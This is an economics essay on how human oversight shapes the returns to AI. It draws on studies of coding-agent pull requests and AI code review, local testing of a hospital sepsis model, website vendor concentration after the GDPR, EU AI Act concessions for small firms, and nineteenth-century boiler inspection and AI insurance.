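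The study does not show whether the doubling was profitable either. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, but He and colleagues did not measure what customers gained from the extra changes. They regard the company as close to a best case, because it set no limits on developers' use of AI and had many new projects.

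### Whether more reviewers mean a larger gain

If oversight raises the return on AI, firms with more review capacity should get more finished work from the same agents. Chen and Stratton's main results do not test this, because they compare firms before and after adoption rather than firms with many reviewers and firms with few. A first test could use the Jellyfish data to rank firms by their pull request wait times before agents arrived, then check whether those with short waits later finished more issues. Even a positive result could reflect better managers or simpler products.

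*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides indirect evidence from developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. In the version that Pipeline Mag summarises, autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%, so the gains shrink as the work gets closer to users. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This elasticity is zero when a firm needs the two in fixed proportions, and it rises as one can more easily replace the other.

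To see what 0.25 implies, suppose AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight in producing output Y. The standard formula is then

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25.

| Output | AI effort of 1 | AI effort of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human effort of 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Human effort of 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.42 |

An extra 20% of human effort adds 0.08 to output before AI effort doubles and 0.21 afterwards. If human effort stays at 1, output cannot exceed 1.26, however much AI the firm adds. The equal weights are an assumption for the example, but the pattern meets Milgrom and Roberts's condition for complements. Human effort here also includes design, testing and decisions about what to release, so the estimate shows that firms need human effort alongside AI, but not how much of that effort must be review.

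DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software workers, concluded in its 2025 report that AI amplifies the strengths and weaknesses an organisation already has. The report put AI adoption at 90%, so differences between organisations probably depended more on how they used AI than on whether they had it. DORA's finding fits the claim about oversight, but it rests on people's accounts of their own organisations, and good review is only one of many strengths that could explain it.

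Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They used AI to sort 3,100 blog posts and online discussions about code review, then built a theory of how agents affect software. In their theory, whether the effect is good or bad depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review, not on AI itself. They present this as a theory for others to test, since their material shows what developers believe rather than what happened to their software.

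### What happens to agent-written changes

Agarwal and colleagues found that public projects on GitHub merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's. This may not contradict the idea of a bottleneck, because the agents' requests were merged faster partly because they received less human review. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, about the same as for changes written by people.

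Even this comparison depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human changes. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. At the company with the doubling target, by contrast, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging.

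*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people and followed the merged ones for 90 days. For their size, the agents' merged changes needed no more follow-up work than the human ones, so they did not cause the maintenance trouble that some developers feared. A pattern that often signals a security flaw, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones.

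Maintainers, the people who run a project, reverted 6.1% of changes from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Cognition's Devin, compared with 11.5% of human changes. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. A firm that chooses a better agent may therefore need less review, as in the first worked example.

These results cover only the changes that maintainers merged, so they do not show that review is unnecessary. Good results could mean that agents write good code or that maintainers reject bad code. Maintainers merged 76% of the human pull requests and 83% of those from Codex, but only 43% of those from GitHub Copilot. Kraishan adds that people may give agents easier tasks. The sample comes from popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025, and agents have improved since then.

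### Letting AI review the code

Many firms have turned to AI to review code too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and managers. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisation relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from both findings.

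Nearly 80% of the firms in the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper had tried an AI review tool by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests. Firms with the same technology thus used it to very different degrees, and adoption figures alone are a poor measure of how much checking AI does.

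Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) summarises a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. The developers said that AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests than those who did not. This comparison may understate the benefit, because developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try an AI reviewer. The habits that developers rated most helpful took place before a human reviewer opened the pull request.

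Time saved also does not measure faults found. The steady rate of reverts at He and colleagues' company suggests that AI reviewers did not let through large amounts of obviously broken code, but it does not show how many faults they caught. They may have missed the same subtle faults as the agents that wrote the code, because of the shared blind spots discussed earlier. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers. A firm could test its AI reviewers with planted faults, as Yin and colleagues propose for human reviewers.

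AI can also save reviewers' time without replacing their judgement. Osmani has coding agents sort batches of incoming pull requests for his open-source projects, which has changed how he spends his time. Help of this kind makes a firm's existing reviewers more valuable, whereas an AI that approved changes by itself would reduce the need for them.

### How long the scarcity could last, and for whom

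Chen and Stratton simulate both possibilities in the November update. According to Woodruff, if review continues at its current pace, software output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. If the model is right, the difference is the gain from faster review. The simulations don't forecast which path firms will take, but a difference that large gives AI companies a strong reason to build better reviewers.

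Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to Eastwood's MIT Sloan article about their research, *AI boosts worker productivity*. If it does, any firm could rent a good AI reviewer, and competing firms would pass much of the gain on to customers. Better agents would also help by sending reviewers cleaner drafts.

But developers may understand their own code less well. In the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Developers used to learn how a system worked by writing it and reading each other's changes, so handing both jobs to AI could leave them with less experience, as Catalini and colleagues expect.

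Knowledge of a firm's code passes part of the copying test, since a rival cannot buy it from a contractor. However, the rival only needs people who know its own code, and it probably has some. In Teece's terms, reviewers and code are cospecialised, like Mazda's engine and its repair shops, but every software firm has its own reviewers and code. Such knowledge can help each firm profit from AI without helping any of them take over the market. The few engineers who understand an important system could also ask for some of the gain as pay.

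Large firms have an advantage in parts of the process with a high fixed cost, such as building a thorough set of automated tests. Size helps less with human review, because an engineer who knows the billing system cannot simply take over reviews of the search engine. Large old firms may even be at a disadvantage. At the company with the doubling target, AI use raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. A start-up has mostly new code, and if it has few users, a mistake does it little harm.

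Some evidence suggests that teams have gained unevenly. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites figures from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams. Runs of its automated processes rose by 59%, but the median team made 7% fewer updates to the main version of its software, so the typical team got no visible benefit from the extra activity. Because the two figures measure different things, they cannot show that a few leading teams took the gain. CircleCI's figures also do not link teams' results to how many reviewers they had.

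Demand for finished software may limit everyone's gain. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use. A firm that removes its review bottleneck may publish more software, but its customers may not have more time to use it.

Small firms can also benefit from AI without building the system or employing specialists to run it, if someone else supplies it in a form that needs little expertise. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI tools into the software its sellers already used. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adopting the tools raised monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest sellers gained the most in proportion to their size. A product listing is easier to check than a change to a bank's payment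 software, so the result may not carry over to riskier work.

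## Hospitals and websites: the fixed cost of checking

The small sellers on the Chinese platform could use AI without their own specialists because the platform had built it for them. A small hospital can also buy its AI ready-made, often from the company that supplies its patient records system. But a model that predicts well in one hospital may predict badly in another, so each hospital has a reason to test it on its own patients. Much of the cost of the test is fixed, because the work is about the same whether the model will assess a thousand patients or a hundred thousand. This kind of oversight therefore favours large organisations, even when everyone can buy the same AI.

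### A sepsis model meets new patients

Epic, the leading supplier of electronic patient records to American hospitals, has a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. Hundreds of hospitals used the model when there was little independent evidence of how well it worked. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it in JAMA Internal Medicine, based on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

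A common measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to a patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 cases. Staff who followed up every alert would have examined about eight patients for each one with sepsis. An alert could have helped most when a patient with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics, but the model flagged only 183 such stays.

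These figures are for an older version of the model. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised it and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This training may make the model more accurate, but it is also more work for each hospital. Any hospital could read Michigan's published results for free, and they were a good reason to be suspicious of the model, but a rural hospital in Kansas could not learn from them how well the model would work on its own patients.

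### The same test at two sizes

Suppose a local test costs $50,000, mostly for staff to extract old records and establish which patients really had the condition. Before the test, the hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that the model works on its patients. If it works, each use is worth $10. If it doesn't, each use loses $20 through false alarms and missed cases.

A hospital that skips the test gains $1 per use on average (70% of $10, minus 30% of $20). A hospital that tests can drop a bad model, so it gains $7 per use on average, before paying for the test. The table compares a hospital that uses the model 1,000 times with one that uses it 100,000 times.

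| | 1,000 uses | 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test per use | $50 | $0.50 |
| Average result without the test | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Average result with the test | −$43,000 | $650,000 |
| Best choice if testing is voluntary | Use the model untested: $1,000 | Test: $650,000 |
| Best choice if testing is compulsory | Do without the model: $0 | Test: $650,000 |

The test pays for itself only above about 8,300 uses, so testing and AI are complements for the large hospital but not for the small one, even though the model, the test and the price are the same for both.

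The large hospital also gets a more precise estimate for its money. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, 1,000 stays include about 70 cases. If the model catches a third of them, the margin of error on that share is about 11 percentage points. With 100,000 stays and 7,000 cases, it is about one point. A small hospital could therefore spend the full $50,000 and still be unsure whether its model is mediocre or very bad.

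If patients and their insurers bear $15 of each $20 loss, the test saves the hospital an average of $1.50 per use, and the hospital needs more than 33,000 uses to break even. Medium-sized hospitals would then skip the test too.

### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her co-authors published the main national study in Health Affairs in January 2025, based on a 2023 survey. According to Healthcare Dive, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others. Hospitals tested more often if they had high operating margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system or had developed their own models.

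The next year's survey, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71%. Among hospitals that used it, the share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 44% to 57%. The table shows how the 2024 figures vary. The last three columns cover only hospitals that used predictive AI, and count those that checked all or most of their models.

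| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored models in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Records system from the leading supplier | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
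| Records system from another supplier | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

A hospital's own size matters less than the simple example implies. Hospitals with more than 400 beds tested no more often than those with 100 to 399, and in 2023 all three size groups were within four points of each other on accuracy. Belonging to a system made a much larger difference, 35 points in 2024. This still fits the fixed-cost argument if size means the size of the whole organisation, because a system with 30 hospitals can test a model once and spread the cost over all of them.

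However, the survey may exaggerate how well the small hospitals in such systems test their models. The question was whether a hospital had evaluated its models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could truthfully answer yes even if its parent had tested the model only on patients in the city. One decision at headquarters can also appear as dozens of answers. For example, for-profit hospitals reported testing for accuracy and for bias at the same rate, 83%, which might reflect the policies of a few large chains.

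Many of the other hospitals did not know whether they tested. In 2024, 82% of users said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 15% answered "don't know", so only about 3% said they had tested none. A hospital whose head of IT does not know whether anyone has tested a model probably has weak oversight, but it differs from a hospital that considered testing and found it too expensive.

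The gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Most of the change came from system members, whose rate rose from 66% to 76%. The rate at independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%, but only around 170 of the independent hospitals surveyed used AI, so a fall of that size could easily be chance.

Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive AI at all. Out of every 100 independent hospitals, about 15 used it and tested all or most of their models, while 22 used it with less testing or none that they knew of. Out of every 100 hospitals that belonged to a system, the figures were 65 and 21. The second figure is nearly the same for both groups, so the gap in use comes from hospitals that tested all or most of their models. One explanation is that hospitals tend not to buy models they can't test, but independent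 hospitals may also lack the money or technical staff to install them.

The gap in use remains after statistical controls. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* controls for hospital size, ownership and location, and finds that members of hospital systems were about 27 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to have adopted machine learning. Large hospitals were 15 points more likely than small ones.

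The 2025 survey shows a smaller gap between hospitals for generative AI, which mostly writes notes and messages, than for predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. System members were 24 points more likely than similar independent hospitals to use predictive AI, but only 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were 8 points less likely to use predictive AI but about equally likely to use generative AI. A doctor can read a draft note and correct it on the spot, whereas checking a risk score requires a statistician and data from many patients. This may partly explain the smaller gap, although the paper emphasises that generative tools depend less on data from the records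 system.

None of these surveys compared the health of patients or the finances of hospitals before and after a test, so they do not show that oversight raises the return on AI. Higher operating margins could also lead to testing rather than result from it, since a profitable hospital can afford a data team whether or not the team brings in any money. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, lists several reasons that Nong and her co-authors suggest for skipping tests. They include cost and a lack of technical skill, which are closely related to a hospital's size, and three reasons that have little to do with size: the absence of a financial incentive, underestimation of the possible harm and a belief that nobody requires a test.

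Even a hospital that profits from good testing would struggle to use it to control a market. Patients seldom know which models a hospital uses, and in an emergency they go to the nearest hospital. Poorer areas may still miss the gains. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that critical access hospitals, other rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models at all.

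### Sharing the cost of a test

Small hospitals can close some of the gap by sharing methods and tools. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a model, check it locally, monitor it in use and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. The Coalition has promoted independent laboratories that would test models for hospitals. In 2024 Epic released free software that compares a model's predictions with what happened to a hospital's own patients.

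Guidance saves a hospital from inventing a method, but someone still has to carry out the test. Suppose $40,000 of the $50,000 in the example pays for methods and software that any hospital could use, and $10,000 pays for work on local records. If 50 small hospitals share the common part, each pays $800 for it and $10,000 for its own records, or $10,800 in total. That is still more than the $6,000 a test is worth to a hospital with 1,000 uses. If better software cuts the local work to $2,000, the total falls to $2,800 and testing becomes worthwhile. Shared services therefore help the smallest hospitals only if they also reduce the local work.

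Pooling patient records would also solve the problem of having only 70 cases to learn from, if the hospitals' patients are similar. If they are not, the pooled test may approve a model that works at most of the hospitals but fails at one. Another option is to buy outside assurance, for example from an insurer that inspects what it covers.

### What websites did when the GDPR arrived

American hospitals could largely decide how much to test, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) left companies less choice. From 25 May 2018, any company that handled the personal data of people in the EU had to audit how it did so, limit the data it used and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it. Fines could reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

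The law created a checking problem for websites because most of them rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or show videos. These vendors often receive data about visitors, so a website might have to answer for the conduct of each one.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. The sample came from the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. A program opened each site's homepage through a connection that appeared to be in France and logged every outside company the page contacted, once just before the deadline and 13 more times by December. The working paper (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) describes the method in detail.

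They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each firm's market share in percent and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. A vendor's market share here is its share of all links between websites and vendors, so the index does not measure sales or profits.

| | Before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
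|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Within a week, websites were using about 15% fewer vendors, and concentration had risen by 17%. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Without Google and Facebook, the concentration index would have fallen from 46 to 43, so the increase came entirely from the two largest companies. Both lost customers even as their share of the market grew. The proportion of websites that used Facebook, for instance, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

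By the end of the year, the number of vendors and the overall index had returned to their starting levels. Advertising, the largest category and the one regulators watched most closely, still had about 6% fewer vendors per site and was about 6% more concentrated. Two much smaller categories, native advertising and tools for improving a site's design, also had fewer vendors and higher concentration than before the law. The rebound could mean that websites relaxed when no fines came, since regulators issued none in this industry until the end of 2020. But websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected sites for comparison. They therefore relied most on the first week after the deadline, when three quarters of the drop occurred.

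### Whether fixed costs explain the shift

More popular websites and those with more advertising cut more vendors, partly because they had more vendors to begin with and more revenue at risk. If the cost of checking vendors had been hardest for small sites to bear, those sites should have cut the most. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the fines explain this, because a site with few European visitors earned little from them but still risked a fine based on its worldwide revenue.

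Fixed costs could matter more for vendors. A vendor has to make its service comply with the law once, whether it serves 100 websites or 10,000, and a website may feel safer with a supplier that has a large legal department. Johnson and colleagues could not separate these effects from the possibility that Google had the better product. They did find that consent pop-ups were not the main cause, because concentration rose by 25 points both among sites with known consent or privacy tools and among those without them. Websites also kept Google and Facebook even though both companies stayed out of the industry's common system for passing on users' consent in 2018, which made them more trouble to use lawfully.

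Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that sites cut their vendors, that concentration rose and that Google gained share while most vendors lost it. But sites that catered to visitors outside the EU, and so were not bound by the GDPR, made cuts too, which the cost of complying with the law cannot fully explain. Some of these sites may have found it easier to run one version for everyone, or been unsure whether the law applied to them. Part of the decline may also have had nothing to do with the GDPR.

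Websites had to check their vendors, and the best-known vendors gained market share. Something similar could happen with AI if every deployer has to vet each of its suppliers. A hospital with time to examine only three AI tools may choose all three from its records supplier and never look at a start-up's. So far, though, the market for generative AI in hospitals seems fairly open. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of the hospitals using it had tools from third parties, and 61% had tools from their records supplier.

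### Voluntary and compulsory checks

Large organisations could end up ahead in both cases, but for different reasons. When testing is voluntary, the large hospital in the example earns $6.50 per use and the small one earns $1, because oversight makes the large hospital's AI more valuable. The small hospital is no worse off than before, unless it loses patients or staff to the large one.

When testing is compulsory, the large hospital changes nothing, because it would have tested anyway. The small hospital gives up AI and loses its $1,000. Any advantage the large hospital gains from the rule comes from having a weaker competitor. A study that finds rising concentration after a new rule, as Johnson and colleagues' did, is therefore not evidence that oversight raises the return on AI. In 2018, oversight at most helped Google by removing some of its rivals from some websites.

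A compulsory test can still be worth having. Suppose a model that fails also does $30 of harm to patients per use, which the hospital does not pay for. With a 30% chance of failure, the small hospital gains $1,000 from using the model untested but causes $9,000 of expected harm. Society is better off if the small hospital does without the model, even if that leaves the large hospital as the only one with AI. A subsidised test would be better still if it cost society less than the good it did, because the small hospital could use the model whenever it worked.

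### Small firms under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, imposes fixed costs of this kind. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applicants, must document it in detail, test it and run a quality management system. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties and made them lighter for smaller firms. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

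Several of the concessions used to apply only to small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees. They now extend to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026). ACT is a trade association that had lobbied for the change.

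- Small firms and mid-caps may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The European Commission has to draw it up, and the bodies that certify AI systems have to accept it.
- Quality management has to be in proportion to a firm's size. Small firms without partner or linked companies may also meet some of the requirements in a simplified way, an option that only firms with fewer than ten employees had before.
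- Small firms and mid-caps get priority in any EU-level "sandbox", where a company can develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.
- Fines for mid-caps are limited to a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. For large firms it is whichever is higher.

Most of this reduces paperwork rather than the cost of finding out whether the AI works. The regulation requires all suppliers to keep the same degree of rigour, whatever their size. Suppose documentation accounts for half the cost of the $50,000 test in the example, and the simplified form halves that part. The test would then cost $37,500, and a firm that has to test would need about 5,400 uses to break even instead of 7,100. Firms between those two sizes could stay in the market, but a firm with 1,000 uses would still be far too small.

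For most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, the limits on fines are €15 million and 3% of turnover. Mid-caps now face the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million. That protects it from a ruinous penalty but also gives it less reason to check its systems, even though a faulty hiring tool does the same damage to an applicant whatever the size of the company that made it.

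A less noticed change could do more to lower the cost of checking itself. If a company adapts another supplier's AI system and becomes the legally responsible supplier of a high-risk system as a result, the original supplier must tell the company about the system's known limitations and how it fails, and give it technical access for testing. A small firm could then start from the larger firm's records of past failures, which Catalini and colleagues expect to be a lasting private advantage. But the duty does not apply if the original supplier has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a supplier may only need to add that ban to its terms to keep its records private.

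## Boiler inspection and AI insurance: oversight bought from outside

A firm too small to test its own AI could pay someone else to do it. Like the contractor's $5 check in the first worked example, such a service could help every firm without giving any of them an advantage. Nineteenth-century factories bought oversight of their steam boilers this way, from insurers that had to pay when a boiler exploded. A few companies now offer something similar for AI, while other insurers are excluding AI from their policies.

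### Exploding boilers and the steamboat laws

In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten, the chief engineer of a British boiler insurer, counted 1,046 explosions and 4,076 deaths between 1800 and 1866. He could suggest a cause for 649 explosions. In 389 of these, the boiler was worn out or badly built, or its internal tubes were too weak, which an inspector might have noticed on a visit. Another 251 involved too much pressure or too little water. These often depended on how workers ran the boiler between visits, and some workers had deliberately wedged the safety valve shut.

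The first American safety laws dealt with steamboats. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed a law that year. Federal judges appointed inspectors for each port, and the inspectors could have no stake in making engines or boilers. *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992) reports that the rules were loosely worded and that accidents continued.

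In 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a second, stricter law, which created nine supervising inspectors and barred passenger steamboats from getting their papers until they complied. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, the law also set standards for boiler construction, safety valves and pressure, and required operators to have a licence.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table averages the paper's yearly rates.

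| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833–1837, before the first law | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–1843 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–1852, before the second law took effect | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–1857 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1858–1860 | 2.2 | 42 |

Explosions became rarer after both the 1838 and 1852 laws, but the rate had already halved before the first one. Langlois and colleagues conclude from a statistical analysis that the 1838 law did not reduce explosions and that the 1852 law reduced them sharply, at least at first.

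Better equipment also helped. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The "doctor pump", which came into wide use shortly before 1852, kept the water flowing. The government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions, partly by blowing up test boilers in a quarry. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules.

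High-pressure steam did not need inspection to spread. It was standard on the western rivers by the end of the 1830s, and travel there grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852. Dangerous boilers were profitable enough for owners to use, since owners did not bear all the harm to passengers and crew. The steamboat laws are therefore better evidence that inspection saves lives than that it raises the return on a technology.

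### An insurer that inspects

The steamboat laws did not cover factories, where inspection began as a private service. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but did not insure them. A British company combined inspection with insurance in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866.

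Insurance by itself can make accidents more likely, because an owner who will be compensated has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose each of 1,000 boilers has a 1% chance of exploding in a year, so about ten explode. An insurer agrees to pay $10,000 for each explosion. The owners become less careful, the chance rises to 1.2%, and the insurer expects to pay $120 per boiler. If a $25 inspection cuts the chance to 0.4%, the expected payment falls to $40. The insurer saves $55 per boiler after paying for the inspection, and only about four boilers explode.

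An inspection can also be profitable without making anyone safer than before. If a $5 visit lowers the chance of an explosion from 1.2% to 1.1%, the insurer saves $10 per boiler, but eleven boilers explode instead of the original ten. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" only when the insurer's efforts more than offset the moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

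Hartford and its competitors spent around half of all premium income on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper from about 1916. Fitch warns that an insurer that cut inspection spending risked a much larger rise in claims. From 1906 to 1915, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous.

These figures show that inspectors found many defects to repair, but not how many explosions they prevented. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports, from Hartford's records, that 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people. Inspectors later found about 18,000 dangerous defects a year, so most such defects would probably not have caused an explosion within the year. Fitch also says that claims fell as inspection continued, but gives no comparison with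 similar uninspected boilers.

Hartford at first charged 1% to 1.5% of the insured sum each year, with higher rates for boilers at higher pressure. From the early 1880s pressure was no longer an important factor in the rate, which suggests that insurers had stopped regarding high-pressure steam as much more dangerous, at least in boilers they inspected. Stronger boilers could explain this change as well as inspection could. By 1913 the average rate was below 1%, though competition and larger insured sums may also have lowered it.

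### Who profited from boiler inspection

A small workshop could buy inspection on much the same terms as a large factory. Fitch recommends a formula for the yearly premium in dollars:

premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10MN

N is the number of boilers, M is the insured sum in thousands of dollars, and L adjusts for travel costs in the district. The $25 per boiler pays for inspection and overheads, and the last two terms pay for claims. Without L, a workshop with one boiler and $5,000 of cover would pay $35.50. A factory with ten boilers and $50,000 of cover would pay $400, or $40 per boiler.

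Boilers were similar enough, unlike the patients of different hospitals, that an inspector could use the same skills from one factory to the next. The insurer could therefore spread the cost of training over all its customers. Small plants were still at some disadvantage because inspectors spent more time travelling per boiler.

The factories that bought this service gained safer boilers but no lasting lead over competitors, who could buy it too. Hartford was the only American boiler insurer for 17 years, which gave it a chance to earn high profits. A rival insurer entered in 1883 and later failed, but liability insurers then began selling boiler policies. By about 1916, thirteen companies sold them.

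Knowledge about boilers also became public. Marten wanted engineers to deposit their accident reports where others could consult them, and compared the reports to a lawyer's precedents. HSB, as Hartford is now called, says in its history that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for making and maintaining boilers. After a boiler explosion and fire killed 58 people in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote detailed boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, which gave manufacturers and inspectors a common standard.

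Insurers kept an important role even after governments made boiler inspection compulsory, and private firms compete to provide it. Most American states and cities now require inspections and let insurers' staff carry them out, usually at no extra charge to policyholders, according to the insurer Cincinnati Financial. In North Carolina, Hartford inspects the state government's own boilers, as the NC Office of State Fire Marshal's *Boiler and Machinery* explains.

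### What insurers cover and exclude in AI

Most business insurance was written without AI in mind. If a policy neither includes nor excludes losses from AI, insurers call the possible cover "silent AI". Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies are still silent on AI. This may be the worst arrangement for safety, because a firm can expect its insurer to pay for AI errors even though the insurer has never examined the AI.

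Insurers have begun to exclude claims arising from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), one of them excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined broadly enough to include any trained system that can create content or responses. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a wider exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

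An exclusion makes a firm pay for its own AI errors, which gives it more reason to check. This works less well if the firm has little to lose. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The average harm is $100,000, but the firm's average loss is only $10,000, because it can lose no more than it owns. Checking that costs $30,000 and prevents 80% of the harm would save the firm only $8,000, so the firm will not pay for it. If the law made the firm insure the full $10 million, and the insurer adjusted the premium to the risk, the same checking could cut the premium by $80,000.

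Other insurers sell policies that name AI failures explicitly. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list 14 such products and endorsements, including these:

| Seller | What the policy is for | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI model that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Available since 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors | Limit of $25 million since January 2026 |
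| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents | Limit of $50 million, with an audit |
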